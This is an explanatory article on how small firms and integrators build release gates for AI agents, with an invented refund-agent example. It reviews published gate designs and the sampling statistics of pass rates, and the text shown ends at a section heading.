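# Release gates for AI agents in small firms and integrators

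## What a release gate is and who runs one

A release gate is the point at which a company decides whether to approve an AI agent for real use, hold it for review or reject it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a customer's record. Software companies have long run similar checks before shipping a program. For an agent, the gate applies to the first installation and to later changes to its instructions, tools or underlying model. The large AI laboratories publish reports on what they release and let outsiders examine it. Outside those laboratories, the company that builds or installs the agent usually runs the gate alone, with its own tests and pass mark.

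### A refund agent for a 40-person shop

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop with 40 employees sells kitchenware and gets about fifty refund requests a day. Its returns policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and excludes engraved items, but neither rule applies to goods that arrive broken. The shop has no software engineers, so it hires an integrator, a company that configures, connects and installs agents for clients. The integrator gives the shop's agent four tools. One looks up an order, one issues a refund of up to $200, one edits the customer's record, and one passes the conversation to a member of staff.

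A customer writes that a casserole dish came cracked. The agent's software sends this message to the language model, along with instructions that contain the returns policy and a description of each tool. The model's output is either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, in this case probably the order lookup. The software runs the lookup, sends the result back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the agent refunds the customer, refuses, or hands the case to an employee. Refunds below $200 don't need an employee's approval.

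Four companies have a part in that conversation:

| Company | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model lab, which trains the language model | The text that reaches its model, within the limits of its contracts; not whether the refund was right | The model itself, and how long old versions stay available |
| Platform vendor, which sells the software for building agents | Logs of conversations and tool use on its platform, as far as clients allow | The cycle that links model and tools, the default safeguards, the choice of models |
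| Integrator | The shop's policy, the agent's set-up, test results, and whatever live logs the shop shares | Instructions, tools, spending limits, tests |
| Deployer, here the shop, which puts the agent to work | Customers, complaints, the bank balance | The returns policy, the agent's permissions, whether it runs at all |

The roles can overlap. A vendor may do the installation, or a shop with one keen employee may build the agent on a vendor's platform. But the company that bears the loss from a bad refund is rarely the one that can alter the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in use or in a pilot. Seventeen built on closed models, whose inner workings the lab keeps private, and 14 used an off-the-shelf model without further training. Some kept an old model running alongside its successor because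 the newer one could break a working agent.

In the example, the integrator both builds and tests the agent. This makes the gate self-graded, meaning that the agent's builder or seller controls the scenarios, the marking and the pass criteria. The shop gets a summary, which might say that the agent passed 96% of its tests, and has little to check that figure against. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 67% of AI adopters in a 2026 UK government survey named limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases as a barrier. The risk for the shop is a false pass, the approval of an agent whose real performance is below the required level.

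### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test specifies an input and the output the code must return. For example, a refund function given an order for $45 delivered 12 days ago must return "approve". The function gives the same answer every time, so a test that passes once will keep passing until someone edits the code.

A language model produces its output piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a range of likely continuations. The same complaint about the same cracked dish can therefore end in a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. If the agent wrongly refuses one such complaint in twenty, a single test run has a 95% chance of showing no error, and ten runs still have about a 60% chance of showing none (0.95¹⁰). Developers can reduce the randomness, but this only partly helps, because customers describe a cracked dish in different words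 and the wording can also change the outcome.

Marking is also harder, because a test that compares the agent's reply with a stored sentence would fail a good apology that was phrased differently. And since what the customer writes next depends on the agent's reply, a fixed script stops making sense almost at once.

The old tests are still useful. If the refund tool's code enforces the $200 limit, an ordinary test can check it, and nothing the model writes can override the limit. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that build agents, makes such tests the lowest of four layers. The higher layers are tests of components working together, tests of whole workflows, and "shadow" runs, in which the agent processes real traffic but its output reaches no customer. AWS lists stopping at the lowest layer as a common mistake, along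 with measuring quality only once, at release. If quality is measured only once, a later update to the underlying model can make the agent worse, and the integrator, who has changed nothing, has no reason to check.

### The parts of a gate

For the refund agent, somebody has to settle the following:

- A decision rule, which turns test results into approval, a hold or a rejection. The shop might ask for 95% of test conversations passed and not one payment to a customer with no right to it.
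- The statistics behind that rule, above all how many test runs it takes before 95% in testing tells the shop much about next month's customers.
- A test suite, meaning the set of scenarios the agent goes through before release. The customer in these scenarios is often a simulated user, a second language model that plays the part.
- Graders, which mark each run as passed or failed. A few lines of code can check whether $45 left the account. Whether the agent explained a refusal properly is a question for a person or another model.
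- Pass criteria, the written rules for what counts as a pass in one test and what overall result permits release. Does a correct refund with a false explanation pass? Someone has to write down the answer.
- A plan for staged release, which gives the agent more users or more freedom in steps, each with its own condition. At first a member of staff might approve every refund, and later only those above $50. Agents that pass their tests do sometimes fail in use, and with small steps such a failure costs less.

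A shop can't hold a meeting for every small change, such as a reworded greeting. AWS recommends matching the check to the risk, with automated gates for low-risk changes and review by subject experts and the business process owner for high-risk ones. Changing how the agent signs off its messages would be low-risk, but raising its refund limit from $200 to $1,000 would surely be high-risk. In a firm of 40, the expert and the process owner may well be the same person, the head of customer service, who also has a queue of emails to answer.

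AWS also describes five levels of maturity for companies. At the lowest level, teams test once, mostly on conversations that go smoothly, and review the outputs by hand. Approval is an informal email or chat message, and nobody has tested the procedure for returning to the previous version. At the middle level, a company has all four layers of tests and sends changes to different approvers depending on how risky the changes are. The scale is advice, and AWS doesn't say how many companies are at each level. AWS also has a commercial interest, since its description of the middle level includes Amazon's own evaluation product.

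### How a frontier lab's release differs

A frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable general models, releases a model before it knows most of what buyers will do with it. So it tests largely for dangers the model could pose wherever it is used, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The lab publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, and gives outside evaluators some access to the model. This work is useful to everyone who later builds on or uses the model, but it can't show whether the kitchenware shop's agent will honour the exception for broken dishes, because the lab has never seen the shop's returns policy or refund tool.

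The best-known US state laws on frontier AI are also aimed at the labs. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later signed a bill that overhauled it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Davis Polk notes that this total includes later training on top of an existing model, and that California's SB 53 has the same threshold.

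The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, a threshold the two states also share. In New York these companies must establish and publish safety protocols. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the state's maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

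An integrator that only writes instructions and connects tools hasn't trained a model, so it isn't a frontier developer under these definitions, and neither is the shop. Neither RAISE nor SB 53 prescribes a gate for the refund agent, though other laws, including the EU AI Act, do put some duties on deployers.

### How common gates are

Nobody seems to have counted release gates in small firms. The nearest evidence comes from people who build agents. Pan and colleagues ran the fullest study of them, holding 20 interviews and collecting 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot.

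Only 31 survey respondents said how they check their agent's work. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people, whether experts, operators or the users themselves. Another language model did some of the grading for 52%, and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could tick several methods, so the abstract's statement that teams "depend primarily on human evaluation" is stronger than the question supports. Some of this checking also happens after release, so it doesn't decide whether the agent should be running. In one of the interviewed companies, for example, engineers carry out the agent's recommendations action by action, which is a sensible way to supervise an agent already in use.

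Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed (75%) had no benchmark set, which the study defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. All of these methods need people who are already using the agent, so the evidence comes too late for a gate before first use. The other five teams built their own sets, one from scratch with expert answers and four from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

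No standard benchmark suited one team building voice agents, because each client had different tools and local dialogue. Another team used no automated evaluation and tuned each client's agent by hand based on feedback.

A team without a benchmark may still have a gate. Someone at the integrator may read a hundred trial conversations and sign a form, which might be a decent check for a small firm. The percentages also don't describe agent builders in general. The researchers started with their own professional contacts and advertised the survey at events and online, and they offer the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". Teams willing to discuss their methods with university researchers probably test more carefully than most, so testing among agent builders overall may be worse than the survey suggests.

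*AlphaEval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents in production, gives similar evidence from a similarly small sample. Of 27 companies with AI products, seven (25.9%) had no explicit evaluation criteria, so they can hardly have had a formal gate. In 70.4% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product. A kitchenware shop has fewer resources for testing than these companies, whose business is AI.

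It is almost as hard to say how many small firms have an agent, though official statistics do break down AI use by firm size. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology, against 49% of those with 250 or more. For the United States, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives figures of below 20% for firms with four or fewer employees and 37% for those with at least 250. In retail, the shop's sector, about 14% of American businesses used AI.

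Such numbers also depend on who answers the survey. Surveys of senior executives put the share of UK firms using AI at around 71%, about twice the ONS figure of 35% for businesses with ten or more employees. The ONS attributes part of the gap to survey method, since an executive may count any use anywhere in the company.

All of these figures count agents together with other kinds of AI. A shop that drafts product descriptions with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent pays out money. The ONS categories run from large language models to robotics but don't include a separate one for agents. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey from 2025, did report agents separately. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. Ingham reports that the share using AI had doubled to 32% in the next survey, of 3,503 businesses interviewed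 between January and April 2026, and reached 52% among larger firms. The 1% is therefore probably out of date, and it covers firms of every size. The figures don't show what share of firms with about 40 people have put an agent to work, or what share tested it first.

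## How a gate turns test results into a decision

The simplest gate compares one score with one threshold and stops the release if the score is lower. *Gates*, documentation from Letta, which makes software for building agents, describes a gate that takes only a few lines of settings. The integrator names a grader, chooses how to summarise its marks, and sets a threshold such as 0.8. The test program runs the suite and exits with code 0 if the agent passed or 1 if it failed. The release software blocks the new version if the code is 1.

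Microsoft's *Eval Gate for Azure DevOps* works the same way for agents made in Copilot Studio. When a developer proposes a change, an automated pipeline loads the changed agent into a shared test environment and runs the evaluations. The change goes through only if the pass rate reaches a threshold the team can set.

Someone has to choose how a gate combines test scores, and that choice can change the decision. In one of Letta's examples, three tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.8, which meets an 80% threshold. But if the gate instead uses the share of tests that score at least 0.7, only two of the three pass, and 67% falls short. Letta can also count a crashed test as zero or leave it out, so an agent with 90 perfect scores and 10 crashes averages either 90% or 100%.

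A single score also doesn't show which tests failed. Suppose the kitchenware shop's refund agent passes 96 of 100 test conversations and the threshold is 95. The gate approves the agent whether the four failures were clumsy apologies or $200 refunds to people who never ordered anything.

### Several measures

The usual remedy is to score different qualities separately and then combine the scores. Letta offers two methods. An "and" gate might require at least 0.8 for accuracy and at least 0.7 for completeness. A weighted average might give accuracy 70% of the weight and completeness 30%, and require 0.75 overall. An agent with 0.65 for accuracy and 1.0 for completeness fails the "and" gate but passes the weighted average with 0.755, because its high completeness score offsets its low accuracy score.

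Some designs limit how much high scores can offset a low one. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, scores an agent from 0 to 100 on each of four things: its behaviour, its instructions and other context, its legal compliance, and its owner's control over it. The four scores are combined into an index by taking their geometric mean, which, with equal weights, is the fourth root of their product. Three scores of 95 and one of 20 have an ordinary average of 76 but a geometric mean of 64.

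A 64 is still fairly forgiving for an agent with a 20 among its scores, so Bousetouane, who works at the agent-testing company ProofAgent.ai, adds hard blocks. A critical safety failure or a breach of the limits on tool use caps the index below the level needed for release. For the shop, paying someone who isn't entitled to the money would be an obvious hard block.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a similar rule on software that sorts support tickets. The readiness score weighs measures such as policy compliance, cost and speed, but a failure on policy fails the gate however high the score is. Maiorano then deliberately removed key safety constraints from the software's instructions. On customer-support tickets, the share sent to the right queue rose from 28% to 35% while policy compliance fell from 97% to zero, so a gate that checked only routing would have approved the altered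 version.

The gate rejected this version and three others that Maiorano had altered. A fall to zero is easy to catch, but in the mildest of the four cases, compliance fell by only two percentage points over about 60 tests. That is roughly one response and could easily be chance.

The two designs also treat missing results differently. Maiorano's harness reports the missing measure, drops it from the score and rescales the remaining weights. This is reasonable when a measure doesn't apply to the task, but if the shop's fraud tests all crashed, the agent could still get a good score from its other results. Bousetouane's index blocks release until the missing evidence arrives.

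### A third outcome

A gate with two outcomes and a 95% threshold treats a pass rate of 94% the same as one of 40%. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes three outcomes instead. A pass rate of at least 95% means approval, and one below 80% means rejection. Anything in between is conditional, meaning an authorised person must review the agent before it goes live. *AgentAssay* (2026) also has a middle outcome, for test results too uncertain to decide either way.

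The software that would enforce Tuan and Sanyal's gate is still only proposed, but they describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers against sanctions lists. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Vietnamese law makes the bank, not the vendor, liable for such a miss. A gate with three outcomes still needs hard blocks, because correct checks on other customers don't make up for a missed match.

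### The AGO gate

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that combines several measures with hard blocks and human review. An IT consulting firm uses it to assess clients' retrieval-augmented generation systems, which find passages in a company's documents and use a language model to write an answer from them. The same decision rule would work for a refund agent, which, unlike these systems, pays out money.

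For each test case, AGO records which measures passed and which failed. Every measure has one of three settings:

- Observe: a failure appears in the report and has no other effect.
- Review: a failure sends the case to a person.
- Block: a failure blocks the case.

Violations on a fixed list block a case whatever the setting. The list includes leaked personal data or passwords, planted instructions, forbidden phrases, missing or wrong source documents, and output in the wrong format. If a consultant sets the personal-data check to "observe" by mistake, a leak will still block the release.

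AGO marks each case as promote (approve), manual review, block or not evaluable, then uses these results to decide on the whole run. If any case is blocked, AGO blocks the run. If no case could be evaluated, the run is not evaluable. Otherwise, if any case needs review or couldn't be evaluated, AGO sends the run to a person. It promotes the run only if it promotes every case.

A gate that approves a release automatically only when no failure needs review is much stricter than one that requires a 95% pass rate, and it gets stricter as the suite grows. If each case has a 1% chance of a failure that needs review, a suite of 100 cases has a 37% chance of producing no such failures (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 200 cases, the chance is 13%. An integrator who adds tests will therefore see fewer automatic approvals, even if the agent stays the same. Zeloni and colleagues accept this because they want the gate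 to pass doubtful cases to people. This approach suits a consulting firm with staff to review those cases better than a shop where the head of customer service does the reviews.

Zeloni and colleagues also say that missing evidence can never lead to promotion. If a model grader returns a malformed score, for example, AGO marks the measure as failed and sends the case to a person, because a made-up zero would look the same as a real score of zero. But the published formula checks only for failures and promotes any case that has some results and no failures, so the guarantee depends on the software recording every missing measurement as a failure.

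A model grader can't block a release until the consultants have compared its marks with human marks for that client. The comparison needs at least 100 cases if it is to support decisions. In one study, a cheap grader produced output that looked flawless but spotted unsupported answers barely better than chance.

AGO also estimates ρ, the probability that the new version's true pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. It starts by treating every possible pass rate as equally likely. After *k* passes in *n* tests, the estimate for a version becomes a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, which narrows as tests accumulate. AGO draws many pairs of values, one from each version's distribution, and counts how often the new version is worse by more than three points. It does this for each category of case and weights the results. By default, AGO blocks the new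 version if ρ is at least 0.8 and asks for review if it is at least 0.5. A stricter profile lowers the review threshold to 0.4.

Suppose the shop's old agent passed 46 of 50 tests and the new one passes 45. With all the tests in one category, ρ is about 0.43. The default profile would promote the new agent, and the stricter profile would send it to a person.

The researchers tested this comparison on simulated results for suites of 20 to 200 cases. The naive rule in the table promotes a version unless its observed pass rate is more than three points lower.

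| Rule | Promoted when truly five points worse | Held or blocked when truly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Naive comparison | 29.3–41.8% | 17.9–43.7% |
| AGO, default profile | 29.8–43.9% | 17.0–39.4% |
| AGO, stricter profile | 22.2–35.1% | 23.8–48.6% |

The default profile was about as good as the naive rule. The stricter profile let fewer worsened versions through but raised more false alarms, and it still promoted over a fifth of the worsened versions at every suite size. Because the firm's client data are private, Zeloni and colleagues give no figures for how the gate has performed in real projects.

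### Five measures and 38 runs

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, March 2026) records real decisions made with another gate. It lists every test run over four weeks for a chat system for marketing analytics. The system combines eight specialised agents and runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company's staff used it, but it had not yet launched to outside customers.

Each change to the main version triggered a run, and there were 38 runs across more than 20 internal releases. The main suite grew from 59 tests to 133, though a few diagnostic runs used smaller sets. The questions came from staff use, failures the team had found, and attacks it made up. Some asked about features that didn't exist, to see whether the system would invent an answer. The median run took about seven minutes, so a small firm could repeat such a test after every change.

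The gate had five measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Target | Rollback line | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed with no recorded fault | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | Follow-up research questions where the system kept track of the conversation | At least 90% | Below 63% | Always 100% |
| Safety | Attacks and off-limits requests that the system handled properly | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
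| Evidence coverage | Answers citing a source, among those that needed one | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |
| Latency | The time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |

A build that meets all five targets gets "promote". If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the build gets "rollback", meaning rejection. Any other build gets "hold", and engineers investigate it.

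The target for task success was easy to meet. The system scored about 92 to 95% before the study, and Maiorano set the target at 80% so that the gate would stop only builds with systemic failures. In a shop with fifty refund requests a day, the gate would allow failures to rise from three or four a day to ten.

The rollback line is also poorly suited to safety, because a build that mishandled 30% of the attacks in the suite would only go on hold, and an engineer could then release it.

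The gate promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in runs 1 and 2, when evidence coverage was 50%. By run 3, coverage was 100%. The two bad builds were consecutive and had the same score, so they may well have had the same fault. Because the gate never put a build on hold, the study can't show whether engineers make good decisions about doubtful ones.

### Which measures mattered

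Maiorano then recalculated the 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed, a method called ablation. Without evidence coverage, the gate would have promoted all 38 builds, including the two bad ones. A gate that checked only task success and latency would have done the same, and so would ordinary software tests alone. Removing the safety measure did not change any of the decisions.

In the run-by-run results, task success, context preservation, safety and latency met their targets every time, so a gate that measured only evidence coverage would have made the same 38 decisions. The safety measure may still be worth keeping after four weeks without a failure, since the next build could be unsafe, but the study offers no evidence that the measure would detect an unsafe build.

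Both bad builds had a task success rate of 100%, so a gate using that score alone would have released a system that left out half the required citations. This is a good argument for separate measures, but they help only if they detect different things. The gate originally had a separate helpfulness score, but it ranked the 38 runs exactly as task success did because both relied on the same fault-detection code, so Maiorano merged them.

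The ablation is weaker as evidence that the whole gate works. It counts a build as a severe failure if the full gate rolled it back, so the full gate can't miss one. Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in a later run, but the same gate made those later decisions. There were no outside customers to complain about a build that the gate had approved.

Maiorano reports that the targets came from results before the study, but explains the 80% evidence target partly as a way to separate the two rollbacks from normal variation. If Maiorano chose or adjusted that target after seeing those builds, catching them didn't test it. The measure is also easy to satisfy because it looks for a sign of a citation without checking whether the source supports the claim. Maiorano acknowledges that a system could game it.

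### Sixty answers marked blind

In the study's most useful check, Maiorano took 60 test cases, 20 that the gate's automatic checks had failed and 40 that they had passed. Two people and a model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each answer without seeing the gate's verdict. They judged whether the answer did the task, invented nothing and stayed within proper limits.

Maiorano measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

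κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one passes an answer. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table below, the counts for the two people are worked out from the published agreement rates and kappas.

| Grader | Rejected, of 40 the gate passed | Rejected, of 20 the gate failed | Agreement with gate | Kappa |
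|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 6 | 66.7% | 0.17 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 63.3% | 0.00 |
| Model grader | 9 | 7 | 63.3% | 0.13 |

Person 2 rejected a tenth of the answers in each group, so knowing the gate's verdict would not have helped anyone predict that person's.

Maiorano explains that the gate and the graders catch different faults. The gate failed 20 cases, 16 of them for being too slow. The other four had gone to the wrong part of the system or had a fault in how the software extracted the measurements. These faults don't show in the text of an answer, so a reader might reasonably accept the answer. The model grader accepted 13 of the 20.

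That explains the cases where the gate was stricter than the graders. The nine answers that the gate passed and the model grader rejected are more worrying. Some broke off, invented feature names, gave stock replies to specific questions, or were in the wrong language. A measure called task success should catch most of these faults. Maiorano's explanation suggests adding a content grader to the gate, which would be sensible, but the study's 36 promotions came from a gate without one.

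Average task success over the 38 runs was 97.9%. If the 40 passed answers were typical of the rest, counting only those the model grader accepted would lower the average to about 76%, below the 80% target. One person's marks would lower it to 83% and the other's to 88%. All three estimates are well below 97.9%, but they are rough because the 40 cases weren't a simple random sample and the two people agreed only modestly with each other (kappa 0.36).

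### The latency rule as printed

The paper's appendix gives the decision rule as a short program. The program returns "rollback" if the build's result on any measure is below 70% of its target. Otherwise, it returns "hold" if any result is below its target and "promote" if none is.

This works for the four percentages, where higher is better. For latency, lower is better, but the program applies the same rule. The target is 15 seconds, so the rollback line is 10.5 seconds. A build with a latency of 9 seconds gets a rollback, one at 12 seconds gets a hold, and one at 20 seconds passes.

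The printed program would give ten rollbacks, 28 holds and no promotions if applied to the 38 published runs. The software that made the real decisions must therefore have used a different rule. The paper's list of thresholds does mark latency as a measure where lower is better. The mistake matters mainly to anyone who copies the program, which Maiorano offers for others to adapt.

Reversing the comparison fixes only part of the problem, because the paper gives no rollback limit for latency. The limit could be 21.4 seconds (the target divided by 0.7) or 19.5 seconds (the target plus 30%). A build with a latency of 20 seconds would be held under the first limit and rolled back under the second. Letta's settings avoid part of the problem because each condition states whether the result must be at least or at most the threshold. Since a decision rule is ordinary code with predictable output,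 an integrator can test it with invented results just above and just below each limit before relying on it.

### Later runs of the same system

*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), a follow-up from August, covers the system's development from February to May. By then the team had raised the latency limit from 15 to 25 seconds, which Maiorano says it did as the set of questions grew. More questions don't in themselves make each answer slower, although harder ones can. In the March study, four of the last five runs had already come within a second of the old limit.

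The rollback rule had changed too. A build is now rolled back only if its overall pass rate is below 60%, and put on hold if it misses any target but stays above 60%. Under this rule, the two bad builds in the March study would presumably have been put on hold, since their task success was 100%. The question-based gate had also grown from five conditions to nine. It put 29 of 83 runs on hold and rolled back none, so people had to make about a third of the decisions.

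The team had also added tests in which a simulated user pursues a goal over several turns. The results were far worse. In 21 runs of the main set, the same kind of decision rule led to one promotion, 13 holds and seven rollbacks. The promoted run had the minimum pass rate, 70%. A good result on the fixed questions did not predict a good result with simulated users. In one example, the system correctly said which option had the highest score, but when the user asked it to apply that option, it only pointed to the settings panel. The refund agent could fail in the same way by explaining the returns policy correctly but not paying the refund.

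The team lets only the fixed questions block a release automatically. The results of the tests with simulated users go to the people who make the manual decisions.

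## What a pass rate can and cannot show

Every gate described so far relies on a sample of the agent's behavior. The kitchenware shop wants to know how its refund agent will treat thousands of future customers, but it has results from perhaps fifty test conversations. Factories faced this problem long before, and engineers call their solution acceptance sampling.

The US military used acceptance sampling to check bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing destroyed the bullets, so inspectors could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle. Inspectors instead tested a random sample from each batch and used the result to accept or reject the whole batch. NIST says the purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable,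 not to estimate its quality. Similarly, if an agent passes 96% of a small set of tests, a firm can't treat that figure as a reliable measurement of the agent.

Bullets are easier to test in one respect, because inspectors can draw a random sample from the batch that soldiers will use. An integrator cannot sample next month's customers, so it writes scenarios and hopes they are representative. The calculations below assume that they are. If they are not, the results are less trustworthy than the figures suggest.

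### The two errors

A gate can fail by passing an agent that is not good enough (a false pass) or by blocking one that is (a needless block). In acceptance sampling, the chance of a false pass is called the consumer's risk, and the chance of a needless block is called the producer's risk.

A sampling plan has two numbers, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains: how many items to test, *n*, and the largest number of defective items, *c*, that still allows acceptance. If an agent fails a share *p* of conversations, and the tests are independent, its chance of approval is

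P(approve) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *c*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. A graph of this chance against *p* is the plan's operating characteristic curve.

Suppose the shop would be happy with an agent that fails 2% of conversations and would never knowingly accept one that fails 10%.

| Tests | Passes required | Chance of approving the 10% agent | Chance of blocking the 2% agent |
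|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 64% |
| 50 | 49 | 3% | 26% |
| 50 | 48 | 11% | 8% |
| 50 | 46 | 43% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95 | 6% | 2% |

With 50 tests, raising the pass mark blocks more bad agents but also more good ones, and lowering it lets more of both through. With 100 tests, the shop can pass fewer bad agents and also block fewer good ones. A 95% pass mark on 50 tests requires 48 passes, and an agent whose true success rate is exactly 95% meets it only 54% of the time.

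*Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, works out the amount of testing from the performance the buyer needs and the risks each side will accept. A firm that starts by picking a round number of tests also sets its risks, but without checking what they are.

### When nothing fails

The shop also wants a hard block on paying customers who have no right to the money. Suppose the agent gets through *n* tests without one such payment. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p*:

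*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent passes all *n* of its tests, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is approximately 3/*n*. For 59 tests, the limit is about 5%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995, or about two months of the shop's refund requests.

95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. Strictly, that isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, but the distinction matters little here. If the shop starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, as AGO does, it can state the result as a probability, and the limit stays almost the same.

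A gate that allows no failures can also block good agents. An agent that fails once in a thousand conversations has only a 74% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, although its failure rate is a tenth of the 1% limit those tests are meant to establish. Allowing one failure makes good agents more likely to pass but raises the number of tests needed to 473.

Only tests that could have exposed the failure count towards *n*. If 40 of the shop's 50 test customers are entitled to their refunds, only the other ten test whether the agent refunds someone who isn't. Ten tests without a failure give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, compared with 5.8% for fifty.

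Standard error bars have zero width when every test passes, as if the agent could never fail. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives a margin of 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of tests. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results, with between 3 and 100 questions in each. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The researchers recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%, or an interval from the same Beta distribution that AGO uses. Either takes a line or two of code.

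### A release blocked at 81.3%

*Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a gate built with software from Langfuse, which sells tools for logging and testing language-model applications. The project grew out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. One baseline run tested Claude Sonnet with a prompt, not a complete agent, on 150 questions about company filings. The model answered 122 correctly, or 81.3%, and the gate required 85%, so it did not pass.

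The 95% Wilson interval for 122 passes out of 150 is about 74% to 87%, so the result is compatible with a true rate above the bar. A system whose true rate was exactly 85% would score this low or lower about one time in eight. Blocking the system may still be right. De Jesus notes that a wrong figure sent to a client would be a reportable incident, while a failed test only leads someone to investigate.

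The gate compares only the average with the bar, so it ignores uncertainty in approvals too. It would pass a system with 129 correct answers (86%), even though the interval runs from 80% to 91%. For evidence that the true rate is at least 85%, a bank would have to require 137 correct answers (91%).

This interval treats the 150 questions as a sample of all the similar questions an analyst might ask. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of guidance on the statistics of AI tests, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions like them. Running the same 150 questions many times would estimate benchmark accuracy precisely. It would help less with generalised accuracy, because the score would still depend on which questions happened to be chosen. When NIST analysed 22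 language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The shop needs to know generalised accuracy, because its customers won't ask only the questions in the test suite.

One of the agents in the Langfuse project drafts updates for investment clients, and a single prohibited phrase such as "guaranteed returns" fails the whole run. This is a proper hard block, but its special test set has ten briefs, and only seven of them push the agent toward a violation. Seven clean results leave an upper limit of 35% on the violation rate for such briefs. The set needs to grow, and De Jesus intends it to as reviewers add failures from live use. Elsewhere, a new prompt raised Sonnet's score on a ten-question sample from 90% to 100%, a difference of one question. De Jesus sensibly counts only runs of the full question set as evidence for reviewers.

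### Reruns until a pass

If the shop requires 40 passes in 50 tests, an agent with a true success rate of 75% passes the gate about 26% of the time. If the integrator may run the suite up to five times and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵, or about 78%.

A team can rerun a suite until it passes without meaning to be dishonest. A test fails, someone suspects a slow server, and the team runs the suite again. Sometimes the suspicion is correct, and repeating tests that crashed is reasonable. Repeating the whole suite because the score was too low is reasonable only if the earlier results still count. If the shop added up all five runs and required 200 passes in 250, it would approve the same agent only about 4% of the time.

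The 78% figure assumes that each test result is random and independent on every run. An agent that failed the same scenarios every time would gain nothing from reruns. Making small edits between attempts doesn't remove the problem, because even an edit with no effect gives the agent another chance to pass by luck.

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k. Marc Brooker (2026) shows on his blog how much higher it can be than the success rate for a single attempt. A 20-sided die lands on any chosen number 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Pass@k makes sense when a program can check many candidate answers and keep a good one. It doesn't suit a refund agent, which gets one attempt and sends the money before anyone checks the result.

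### Eight successes in eight runs

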